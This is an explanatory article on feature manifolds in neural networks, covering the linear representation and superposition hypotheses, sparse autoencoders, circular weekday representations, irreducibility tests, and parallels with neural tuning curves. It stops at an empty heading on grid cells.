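# Feature manifolds: concepts that neural networks represent in several dimensions, and how sparse dictionaries fragment them

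## Activations, directions and sparse dictionaries

A feature manifold is a curve or surface in a neural network's activation space (the space of its possible internal states) on which position encodes the value of a concept, such as the day of the week or the number of characters in a line of text. Feature manifolds are a topic in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that examines the inside of a trained network to work out how it computes its outputs. Most methods in that field make the simpler assumption that each concept corresponds to one direction in activation space. Sparse autoencoders, the best known of these methods, have this assumption built into their design, and they tend to split a concept that lies on a curve across several directions.

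### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, the model represents each token by a list of *d* numbers called the activation vector. This vector is also a point in *d*-dimensional space, so activations can be described using distances, angles and directions.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the activation vector that matters most is the residual stream. It starts out as an embedding, a fixed vector that the model looks up for the token, and each layer adds something to it. After layer $\ell$ the residual stream is

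$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer *k* added and $m_k$ is what its MLP layer added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

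Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes how much weight the current token should give to itself and to each earlier token, reads from the ones with high weight, and adds the result to the current token's stream. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, usually to get a longer list of numbers called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back into the stream.

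Because that function acts on each neuron separately, a single MLP neuron can have its own meaning. The residual stream has no such neuron-by-neuron function. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to mean anything, so researchers look for directions instead.

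### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the distance along that direction gives the concept's strength. The intuition comes from word embeddings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the example that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", gives the vector for "queen".

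Suppose a toy activation space has two dimensions, and the model writes "this text is French" along (0.6, 0.8) and "this text is a question" along (0.8, −0.6). Both vectors have length 1, and they are at right angles. For some French question the model might add 2 units of French and 1 unit of question:

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0)

Neither coordinate of the result means "French" or "question", but a later layer can still recover both amounts with inner products, which multiply matching coordinates and add the results. The French direction gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2, and the question direction gives 2.0 × 0.8 − 1.0 × 0.6 = 1. Sums like this do lose information about how the concepts relate. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) give the example of adding a duck vector to a capybara vector. The sum is the same whichever animal is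 sitting on the other.

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weaker one, which covers only some. They find plenty of support for the weaker version. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a single vector often changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. They also list several counterexamples to the strong version, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

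Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the usual wording conflates two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Behaving linearly means that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity but not its meaning. Olah thinks the claim about linearity is the more fundamental one, and the evidence from classifiers and added vectors supports that claim. The evidence does not establish how many dimensions a feature has, because each point on a curve also defines a direction, which a classifier can detect and a researcher can add.

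### More concepts than dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs to represent far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent the additional concepts by using directions that are almost at right angles. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of the angle between two vectors, is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

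Two concepts interfere whenever the cosine between their directions is not 0. If a third concept, "cooking", lies along (1, 0) in the toy space, the French question above gives a cooking reading of 2, although it doesn't mention food. Interference tends to be much smaller in large spaces, since two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes that the number of concepts that fit along almost orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the dimension.

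Small overlaps still add up when many concepts are present at once, so superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that most features must be absent for any given token. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions superposition requires. Suppose there are *m* possible features, at most *k* are active at a time with values between −1 and 1, and a linear readout must recover each value to within ε. If the inner product of every pair of directions is smaller than ε/*k* in absolute value, the active features together disturb any one reading by less than ε. For a fixed ε, a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough, so for fixed *k* the number of features can grow exponentially with the dimension. They also proved that a linear readout cannot improve much on the *k*² factor, whereas nonlinear decoding needs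 only about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions.

They also found that the direction along which a model writes a feature need not be the best direction for reading it, which matters for the dictionaries below. For example, the vector that reads "cat" must be nearly perpendicular to the vector that writes "happy", but the vectors that write "cat" and "happy" can overlap a good deal.

Small networks use superposition under the right conditions. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained tiny networks to compress many synthetic features into fewer neurons. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) explains that purely linear networks kept the most important features and dropped the rest, as did nonlinear ones if most features were active most of the time. Superposition appeared only when the features were sparse and the network was nonlinear. The evidence for large language models is less direct.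 Many of their neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, as superposition would produce, but Barez and colleagues cite work showing that such neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, one can try to recover the set from data. That is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on activations from a finished model. The notation here follows Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*. Let *x* be an activation vector with *n* numbers, and let the dictionary have *M* entries, with *M* much larger than *n*. The encoder computes

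$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ is a reading direction. The encoder takes its inner product with *x* and adds an offset, and the ReLU function then replaces negative results with zero. This gives *M* activations, nearly all of them zero in a well-trained SAE. The decoder rebuilds the original vector from them:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Column *i* of $W_{dec}$ is a writing direction $d_i$, so the reconstruction is $f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$ plus an offset. A dictionary feature is one unit of the SAE, with its row in the encoder and its column in the decoder. Papers usually shorten this to "feature", which can confuse readers because the language model may not use anything that corresponds to what the SAE has learned. According to Barez and colleagues, when an SAE is retrained from a different random starting point, often fewer than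 half of its dictionary features reappear.

Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The squared error measures how inaccurate the reconstruction is, the penalty *S* discourages using many dictionary features at once, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error.

The obvious choice for *S* is L0, the number of nonzero activations. Early SAEs instead used L1, the sum of the activations. The two measures can disagree. For example, (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both have an L1 of 3, but their L0 values are 1 and 3. Early SAEs used L1 because training follows the slope of the loss in small steps, and a count has no slope to follow. Lowering an activation from 1.00 to 0.99 reduces L1 slightly but doesn't change L0.

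L1 also shrinks the activations that ought to be there. Suppose a single dictionary feature, with a writing direction of length 1, reconstructs an activation vector of length 2 that points exactly along that direction. With λ = 0.4 the L1 loss is (2 − *f*)² + 0.4*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1.8, so the SAE systematically underestimates the activation. Under L0 the penalty is 0.4 for any activation above zero, so the loss is lowest at the correct value, 2. An SAE could also halve the L1 penalty without changing its reconstruction, by halving all its activations and doubling its writing directions. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of the writing directions, or by multiplying each activation by that length inside the penalty.

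Newer designs avoid L1. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. The JumpReLU design of Rajamanoharan and colleagues learns a threshold for each dictionary feature, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. It trains directly on L0, using an approximate gradient. In all these versions, each dictionary feature writes along one fixed direction, and training favours explanations that use few features. This shared assumption causes the problems discussed later.

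Some variants of the SAE keep the encoder and decoder but change the inputs and outputs. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so it can serve as a sparse replacement for the MLP (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK*). A cross-layer transcoder also predicts the MLP outputs of later layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It reads several layers at once and rebuilds all of them from one shared set of dictionary features.

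### Finding structure and testing it

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to look at a set of activation vectors. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting the first two or three of these components often reveals a curve. But PCA ranks directions by variance, which is a poor guide to what a model uses. Barez and colleagues report that in recent benchmarks PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at detecting concepts. Olah warns against dismissing the later components as noise when a curve looks clean in the first few, because the later ones may be what keeps nearby points on the curve far enough apart for the model to distinguish them.

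A linear probe is a linear function that researchers fit to labeled activations, for instance to tell French text from English. If the probe works on new text, a single inner product can extract this information from the activations, though the model may not use it.

To find out whether a model uses the information in an activation, one has to change the activation and measure the effect on the output. Ablation removes part of an activation, typically by setting that part to zero or to its average. Patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another input. For example, one might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", copy one activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, and check how far the prediction moves from Paris towards Rome. A large shift is good evidence that the activation carries information about the city which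 the rest of the model uses. If the prediction doesn't shift, the result is harder to interpret, because models often have redundant pathways and another one may have produced the same output.

### Seven days on one line

A single direction suits concepts that are present to a greater or lesser degree, such as French text, questions and cooking. The day of the week, by contrast, has seven values arranged in a cycle.

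No arrangement of the days of the week along one direction gets all the distances between them right. If a model placed Monday at 1, Tuesday at 2 and so on up to Sunday at 7, Monday would be one step from Tuesday but six steps from Sunday, although both are one day from Monday. The order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday keeps each day within two places of the days before and after it in the week, but it puts Sunday next to Wednesday, which is three days away.

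Seven separate directions at right angles would avoid that but lose the order, since every day would be equally far from every other. Placing the days at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1 keeps the order. Each day is then about 0.87 from both of its neighbours, Sunday and Monday included, while days three apart are about 1.95 from each other. Moving forward one day is a rotation by a seventh of a turn. The circle takes two dimensions, and neither means much without the other.

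Language models seem to contain such circles. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) counted circular representations of weekdays and months as evidence against a strict reading of the linear representation hypothesis. Olah suggests looking at the space between the days. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence that the representation is continuous, rather than seven points that happen to form a ring. Each feature in an SAE's dictionary can write along only one direction, so the SAE has to combine several features to represent a circle.

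## What makes a feature multidimensional

Whether a circle of weekdays contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on whether the hypothesis requires features to be one-dimensional or only to behave linearly. Olah drew this distinction in response to *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), the first version of the paper that reported the weekday circle. The final version, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), explains that its circles are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

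Olah thinks most interpretability methods would need little change if some features turned out to be multidimensional. But if features didn't behave linearly, researchers would have to reopen basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights.

### Why a linear manifold is a cone

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah calls the two conditions for linear behavior "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling" (a longer vector means more of the same thing). Neither condition limits the number of dimensions, so a curve or surface of the right shape can satisfy both.

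Addition works if the manifold lies at right angles, or nearly so, to the other features, though Olah adds that this condition is not strictly necessary.

Scaling constrains the shape much more. If a vector represents Monday, every positive multiple of it must also represent Monday, so Monday occupies a ray starting at the origin (or at some other fixed point, if the model adds a constant offset). The same holds for every other point on the manifold. Together the rays form a cone, and the manifold shrinks to a single point as the intensity falls to zero. Since all points on a ray have the same meaning, a change in meaning requires a change in angle.

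For the days of the week, such a cone could have the form

$$r\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ 1)$$

where the angle θ gives the day and *r* gives the intensity. With Monday at θ = 0, a strong Monday might be (2, 0, 2) and a weak one (0.5, 0, 0.5). Engels and colleagues saw roughly this shape in their data. The first principal component of the weekday activations tracked intensity, the circle appeared in the second and third, and they suggest thinking of the whole structure as a cone.

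A concept laid out along a single ray fails the scaling condition. If the year 1900 sat at distance 2 from the origin and 1950 at distance 3 in the same direction, then weakening 1950 by a third would turn it into 1900. Even a straight segment avoids this if the full line through it misses the origin, because each of its points then lies in a different direction from the origin.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write the same idea as a formula for the representation of an input *x*:

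$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f \in F(x)} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x)$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the set of features present in the input, and $\rho_f(x)$ is a positive number measuring how strongly feature *f* is present. The unit vector $v_f(x)$ lies in a subspace reserved for that feature, and its direction gives the feature's value. The ordinary one-dimensional hypothesis is the special case in which $v_f$ is the same for every input.

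Olah considered a third condition, that a linear function should be able to read a feature's intensity with little noise. Separate one-dimensional features automatically meet this condition if they are nearly at right angles. Neighboring points on a manifold are nearly parallel by design, so it is harder to read one value without picking up its neighbors. Olah was unsure how to formalize the condition or whether it belonged in the definition, and left it out.

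*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for distinguishing linearity from dimension. A one-dimensional feature corresponds to a line through the origin, and a *k*-dimensional feature to a *k*-dimensional subspace. An invertible linear map sends every subspace to one of the same dimension, so a linear change of coordinates preserves both kinds of feature.

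### Reducible and irreducible features

Olah's conditions describe how a multidimensional feature should behave, but they don't distinguish one from several simple features plotted together. Any two directions span a plane, so plotting "French" and "question" on the same axes doesn't make them a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues wanted a test that could make this distinction.

They define a feature as a function **f** that assigns a vector of $d_f$ numbers to some of the possible inputs. The feature is active on those inputs. Over a large body of text, the vectors form a cloud of points in $d_f$ dimensions. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift this cloud, then split its coordinates into two groups **a** and **b**, so that at least one of two things is true:

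- The cloud is separable: **a** and **b** are statistically independent, so p(**a**, **b**) = p(**a**) p(**b**).
- The cloud is a mixture: it consists of two populations that don't overlap, and in one of them **b** is always zero. Formally, p(**a**, **b**) = *w* p(**a**) δ(**b**) + (1 − *w*) p(**a**, **b**), where *w* is the share of that population and δ puts all its probability at zero. The typical case is a pair of features that never occur together.

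A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either. The points of a continuous circle are an example. Their two coordinates have zero correlation, so PCA can't show that they belong together, but they are not independent, since a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0. Rotating the circle doesn't make them independent, because it looks the same after any rotation. A Gaussian cloud, by contrast, is always separable, since rotating it so that its long and short axes line up with the coordinate axes makes the coordinates independent.

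Real activations are noisy and almost never meet these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two indices. The separability index is

$$S(\mathbf f) = \min I(\mathbf a;\mathbf b)$$

where *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing **a** reduces uncertainty about **b**, and the minimum runs over all the ways of rotating and splitting the cloud. A value near 0 means that some rotation makes the parts independent. The ε-mixture index is

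$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf f) = \max_{\mathbf v,\,c}\ P\!\left(|\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f(t)+c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E[(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f(t)+c)^2]}\right)$$

In two dimensions, this means drawing a thin band across the cloud and moving it until it covers as many points as possible. The index is the fraction covered, and a high value suggests a mixture. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of online reading notes, gives the example of a plane in which 60% of the points lie along one axis and 40% along the other. A band along the first axis covers 60% of the points, so the index is about 0.6.

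For the days of the week, with ε = 0.1, the most favorable rotation still left about 0.95 bits of dependence between the coordinates (*S*), and the best band covered a fraction of about 0.475 of the points (*M*). On synthetic data, an irreducible feature scored 2.68 on *S* and 0.18 on *M*, and a reducible one scored 0.37 and 0.64. The days of the week fall between the two on both indices.

They do stand out from the other clusters of dictionary features in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most of those clusters have an *S* below 0.2 and an *M* above 0.4, which suggests that separability distinguishes the weekdays more than the mixture index does. When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 clusters by combining the indices, weekdays came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. Combining the indices differently moved months down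 to 105th. The indices are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but there is no natural cutoff between reducible and irreducible features.

Engels and colleagues note another limitation, which is that the definitions are purely statistical. They depend on how often values occur in a set of texts, not on what the model does with the feature. An appendix to the paper gives an alternative based on interventions. Suppose that copying only the part of an activation inside some subspace from one prompt to another always changes the model's answer to that of the first prompt. If the subspace has more than one dimension and no smaller subspace has this property, the representation is multidimensional. This definition is closer to what interpretability researchers want to know, but it requires choosing prompts in advance, so researchers can't use it to search for unknown features. Engels and colleagues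 kept the statistical version for that reason.

### Superposition with planes instead of lines

With these definitions in place, Engels and colleagues revised the superposition hypothesis. In the original version, a hidden state is a sum of many sparse one-dimensional features, each multiplied by its own direction. In their version it is

$$\mathbf x(t) = \sum_i \mathbf V_i\,\mathbf f_i(t)$$

where each $\mathbf f_i$ is a sparse, irreducible feature with a small number of dimensions, and the matrix $\mathbf V_i$ places it in a subspace of the hidden state. The subspaces must be almost orthogonal: a vector of length 1 from one subspace and a vector of length 1 from another may have an inner product of at most δ in absolute value. Engels and colleagues call this the multidimensional superposition hypothesis.

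An exponential number of such subspaces still fits. The proof starts with a large set of almost orthogonal vectors and groups them into blocks. If the vectors overlap by at most δ, two blocks of $d_{max}$ vectors span subspaces that overlap by at most $\delta d_{max}/(1-\delta d_{max})$. For planes built from vectors with δ = 0.01, that is about 0.02. For a fixed tolerance on the overlap between subspaces, the number that this construction guarantees grows as

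$$\frac{1}{d_{max}}\,e^{\,C\,d\,\delta^2/d_{max}^2}$$

with *C* a constant and *d* the dimension of the hidden state. Going from lines to planes therefore divides the exponent by four. Engels and colleagues also proved an upper limit, but it is exponentially larger, so the real cost of extra dimensions is unknown. If the guaranteed number is close to the truth, a model that needs many features has a strong incentive to fit each one into as few dimensions as possible.

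### Hard cases

Every place has both a latitude and a longitude, so the pair is not a mixture. Engels and colleagues give it as an example of a separable feature because they regard the two quantities as independent, though this is only roughly true of the places people write about, which are mostly on land. By their definition, a map inside a model is therefore two one-dimensional features, even though it looks like a surface.

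In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) built such a map by training a small network to name the compass direction from one of the 1,000 largest US cities to another. A linear probe could predict the coordinates of cities it was not trained on (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect). When they kept only the coordinate directions and erased the rest of each city's vector, the network still got 93% of its answers right, down from 98%. When they erased only the coordinate directions, accuracy fell to 22%. So the network computes with latitude and longitude as separate linear quantities, but these quantities fail Olah's scaling condition, since doubling a coordinate gives a different place instead of a stronger version of the same one.

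Suppose a model gives each of ten equally common dog breeds its own direction, an arrangement called a one-hot code. A token about a beagle activates only the beagle direction. The activations span many dimensions, but the beagle coordinate is zero for nine tokens in ten. The mixture index is therefore at least 0.9, and the feature reduces to ten simple ones.

Under the strict definition, seven exact points on a circle, one for each day of the week, would also be a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the data and the rest lies elsewhere. The circle avoids this classification only if there is noise around the points or there are actual values between them. Olah's example of "midnight on Tuesday" matters because it is such a value. Engels and colleagues agree that values between the days would lower the mixture index, although their relaxed definition doesn't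 require any.

They looked for such values in Mistral 7B, an open language model, using phrases such as "very late on Monday". In a plane fitted to the ordinary weekdays, the activations for very early and very late moved toward the previous and the following day. A continuous circle would produce this shift, but so would a model that partly activated Monday and Tuesday at the same time, because the sum would also land between them. On a circle of radius 1, an equal blend of neighboring days lies about 0.90 from the center, and the difference is hard to see in a noisy plot.

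**Memory in recurrent networks.** Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a case that breaks the scaling condition in another way. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single state vector, to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from a set of 30. The smallest GRUs gave each token one direction, wherever it stood in the sequence, and used the length of the vector to record its position. With made-up scales, the sequence "c, a, b" would become

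$$1.0\,\mathbf e_c + 0.1\,\mathbf e_a + 0.01\,\mathbf e_b$$

To repeat the sequence, the GRU outputs the token with the largest contribution, here "c". It then receives that token as its next input and removes it from the state, which leaves "a" as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. The vectors still combine by addition, but lengthening a token's vector moves the token earlier in the sequence rather than making it more strongly present. All the positions also share the same directions, so none has its own subspace.

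To test this, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace individual tokens in the stored sequence. In GRUs with 48 and 64 dimensions, swapping the linear subspace assigned to each position almost never produced the intended output. Adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position, did so 83% and 87% of the time. In the GRU with 1,024 dimensions, the subspace method worked perfectly and the scaled method worked 94% of the time, so the scaled method's success doesn't by itself prove that a network uses an onion representation. The failure of linear subspaces in the small networks is better evidence, as is the finding that probes could decode those networks' states only by removing the tokens one by one.

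Using magnitude saves space, since a separate direction for every token at every position would require nearly 300 directions. But it suits only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers use it. Their result raises the possibility that the scaling condition fails in language models, but is not evidence that it does.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists both the weekday circle and the onion representation as counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as linear directions. Under Olah's distinction, the circle is evidence only against one-dimensionality, while the onion is evidence against linear behavior.

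Lee and colleagues also argue that a claim of linearity means little until one specifies the model, layer, feature and data. They cite a network trained on games of Othello, where whether the information looked linear depended on the choice of feature. Linear probes asked to tell black pieces from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

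### The objection that a manifold is only a collection

Even a continuous circle that passes every test might be nothing more than a set of ordinary one-dimensional features. The argument goes like this:

1. Every point on a linear manifold defines a ray with a fixed meaning, and a ray with a fixed meaning is a one-dimensional feature.
2. To detect or add one particular meaning, such as Monday, a researcher or a later layer needs only that ray.
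3. Every subspace has a basis, so a few fixed directions, in suitable amounts, can produce any point on the manifold.
4. One-dimensional features therefore already account for the manifold, and calling it a feature in its own right adds nothing.

Olah describes a linear multidimensional feature as an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, and finds it plausible that any such feature can be described in terms of a basis. Engels and colleagues likewise note that a multidimensional feature can be written as a sum of lower-dimensional ones. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) gives the current form of the objection to multidimensional features. It argues that the days of the week as a whole may not be one-dimensional, but any actual instance, such as Monday, is a linearly separable point, and "Friday the second" is a combination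 of several sparse activations.

Collections of linear readouts also work well in practice. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied activations in which a language model represents Gaussian distributions with different means. Nine linear probes, each for a different mean between 300 and 700, described the resulting manifold very well. But the manifold was curved, so no single direction was valid along its whole length.

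The reply to the objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the third premise, because a set of one-dimensional features can describe the manifold without the model having such a set. If the manifold is continuous, there are infinitely many rays, and Olah points out that none of them is privileged.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) formalizes the one-dimensional view by writing a representation as *f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*). The columns of the matrix *A* are the feature directions, and *z*(*x*) is a list of non-negative amounts, at most *K* of which are above zero. The theory concerns dictionaries in which removing one entry would force some input to use twice as many entries. The seven days of the week fit this description if they are isolated points on a circle. Each day needs one entry. Without an entry for Tuesday, its vector would need two entries, because it is about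 0.8 times the sum of Monday's and Wednesday's vectors.

For a full circle, by contrast, a dictionary with one active entry per point would need infinitely many entries. If two entries can be active at once, three directions at 120° to one another are enough to reach every point, and rotating all three together by any angle doesn't make the description longer. Sparsity then gives no reason to prefer one set of directions over another, so there is no fact about which one-dimensional features the model "really" uses.

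Treating the circle as one two-dimensional feature avoids the problems of two alternatives. Treating each ray as a feature preserves intensity as scaling but requires infinitely many features. Treating the coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, as the features requires only two, and a linear probe can read both, but this violates intensity as scaling. Prieto and colleagues point out that scaling a cosine gives a different cosine, possibly an invalid one, rather than a stronger signal of the same value.

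This reply depends on the feature being continuous. The objection is much stronger if a model only ever represents seven separate days, and Prieto and colleagues offer an explanation for the circle that doesn't require a multidimensional feature. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of Wikipedia text and trained an autoencoder to compress each list into 1,000 numbers. Each month was a yes-or-no feature, yet the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

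The circle appears because neighboring months tend to occur in the same texts. January, for example, occurs with December and February more often than with August. When space is short, the autoencoder can save capacity by giving related words similar directions, so that when one is present it helps reconstruct the other. Given more space, the autoencoder moved the months' directions closer to right angles with each other, and the circle disappeared. A circle in a plot is therefore weak evidence for a multidimensional feature, even when the items on it are in the correct order.

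Prieto and colleagues propose distinguishing presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which record a quantity. If presence-coding features form a circle, its arrangement should reflect how often they occur together in the data. But a network trained to add numbers modulo 113 formed a circle even though its training data contained no such correlations, so the task itself must have produced it. Weekdays and months in a large language model are harder to classify because their names co-occur in cyclical patterns and are also useful for calculating with dates. For these, interventions that test whether the model calculates with the circle are better evidence than the circle's shape.

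### What superposition leaves unexplained

Jake Mendel made a related argument a month before Olah's note, in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024). In his thought experiment, an SAE works perfectly and a researcher can describe each of its dictionary features in plain words. Someone else must then use these descriptions to build an activation space that works equally well. Under the superposition hypothesis, any nearly orthogonal set of directions should work, because the vectors' exact placement carries no further information.

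Mendel thinks the copy would be worse, because the days of the week lie in order on a circle in the original, and a random placement would lose that order. On this view, the finding matters because the weekdays are in sequence, not because they are similar or share a subspace. Providing the SAE's decoder matrix would restore the order, but Mendel doesn't count that as an explanation, because nobody understands what the matrix contains.

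Mendel also suspects that circles are only the most visible part of a much larger structure. They are easy to see in a two-dimensional plot, and earlier work on modular addition had led researchers to look for them. Two-dimensional maps of dictionary features show much other organization, with related features close together. Mendel considers three outcomes: separate explanations for individual shapes, a general theory of feature placement that supplements superposition, or a new theory that replaces superposition.

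Mendel partly concedes a weakness in the argument by allowing that a sophisticated account might also specify the correlations between features. A later reviewer of Apollo Research's post objected that this concession undermines the argument, because the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the vectors themselves. The autoencoder experiment supports this objection, since correlations alone were enough to put the months in order, though they would not have been enough for the circle in the modular-addition network.

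The multidimensional superposition hypothesis partly answers Mendel's challenge. It includes the order of the days in its description of a single feature, so a copy built from that description would preserve the order. But it doesn't specify how separate features should lie relative to one another, except that they should be almost orthogonal, and most of the organization in those two-dimensional maps is between separate features.

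### Intrinsic and ambient dimension

Calling a circle a "multidimensional feature" is confusing because a circle is a one-dimensional curve, but there are two ways to count its dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. For a circle it is 1, because an angle is enough. The ambient dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold, which for a circle is 2. The $d_f$ of Engels and colleagues is the ambient dimension. Treating intensity as another coordinate can raise each number by one. For example, the weekday cone has an intrinsic dimension of 2 and an ambient dimension of 3.

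The ambient dimension can be much larger than the intrinsic one. Modell and colleagues took the weekday and month activations from Mistral 7B, rescaled every vector to length 1 to remove intensity, and plotted three principal components instead of two. The loops looked like circles from above, but they bent up and down along the third component.

Modell and colleagues suggest that the extra bending lets later layers read out more functions of a feature's value. Suppose a quantity *z* runs from 0 to 1. If the model stores it along a straight line, a linear readout can only rise or fall steadily with *z*, so it cannot peak in the middle of the range. If the model stores *z* and *z*² in separate directions, the linear readout *z* − *z*² peaks at *z* = 0.5. In their construction, the curve must bend through *p* + 2 dimensions for a linear readout to have access to every polynomial up to order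 *p*, though the curve's intrinsic dimension is still 1.

Bending can also make the straight-line distance between two points a poor measure of how far apart their values are, because the line may cut across a fold. But Modell and colleagues proved that the length of any path on the manifold is proportional to the length of the corresponding path between values, provided that the cosine similarity of nearby points falls smoothly with the squared distance between the values they represent.

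Researchers in this area use the word "manifold" loosely. In mathematics, a manifold looks like ordinary flat space around every point, so it cannot have branches, and the tip of a cone is not a smooth point. Modell and colleagues define a feature as any set of values with a distance between them, and they speak of representation manifolds even when the set is a tree or a handful of separate points, such as the seven days of the week with nothing between them. Prieto and colleagues more strictly distinguish feature manifolds, which come from value-coding, from geometric arrangements that only mirror co-occurrence, so the ring of months in their autoencoder doesn't count as a feature manifold.

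## Manifolds in brains and in earlier artificial networks

Neuroscientists described neural activity as movement around rings and across surfaces before interpretability researchers looked for such shapes in language models. Researchers also found these shapes in image classifiers and in small networks trained on artificial tasks. Some studies only describe a shape, while others also test where it comes from or whether the network uses it.

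### Tuning curves and two ways to code a value

Rats and mice have neurons that respond to the animal's location or heading. A place cell fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, and a boundary cell fires when the animal is near an edge. A head-direction cell fires fastest when the animal faces one particular way and slows down as it turns away. Neuroscientists describe such cells with tuning curves, which plot a cell's response against a variable such as heading. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) liken some dictionary features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, to place cells and boundary cells.

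A single head-direction cell indicates an animal's heading only roughly, but the activity of a group of them traces out a manifold. Suppose eight cells have preferred directions 45° apart. Each fires at a rate equal to the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the animal's heading, or at zero if that cosine is negative. When the animal faces north, the north cell fires at 1, the northeast and northwest cells at about 0.71, and the rest at 0. When it turns to the northeast, the pattern shifts by one cell. The eight rates are a point in eight-dimensional space, and as the animal turns full circle, that point travels around a closed loop. The loop's intrinsic dimension is 1, although it bends through several dimensions.

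The alternative is a single neuron whose firing rate equals the heading, say 0 for north and 90 for east. Thorpe (1989) called this "variable coding" and used "value coding" for the scheme with a separate unit for each range of values. Walters (1987), in *Properties of Connectionist Variable Representations*, had already drawn a similar distinction for artificial networks between variable-unit and value-unit representations, with an intermediate kind.

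Variable coding needs only one unit, but because it stores a cycle along a single direction, the heading jumps from 359 back to 0 degrees and no linear readout can peak at east. Value coding avoids both problems but needs more units. Thorpe's term "value coding" is narrower than the "value-coding features" of Prieto and colleagues, which record a quantity by any scheme.

### The torus of grid cells

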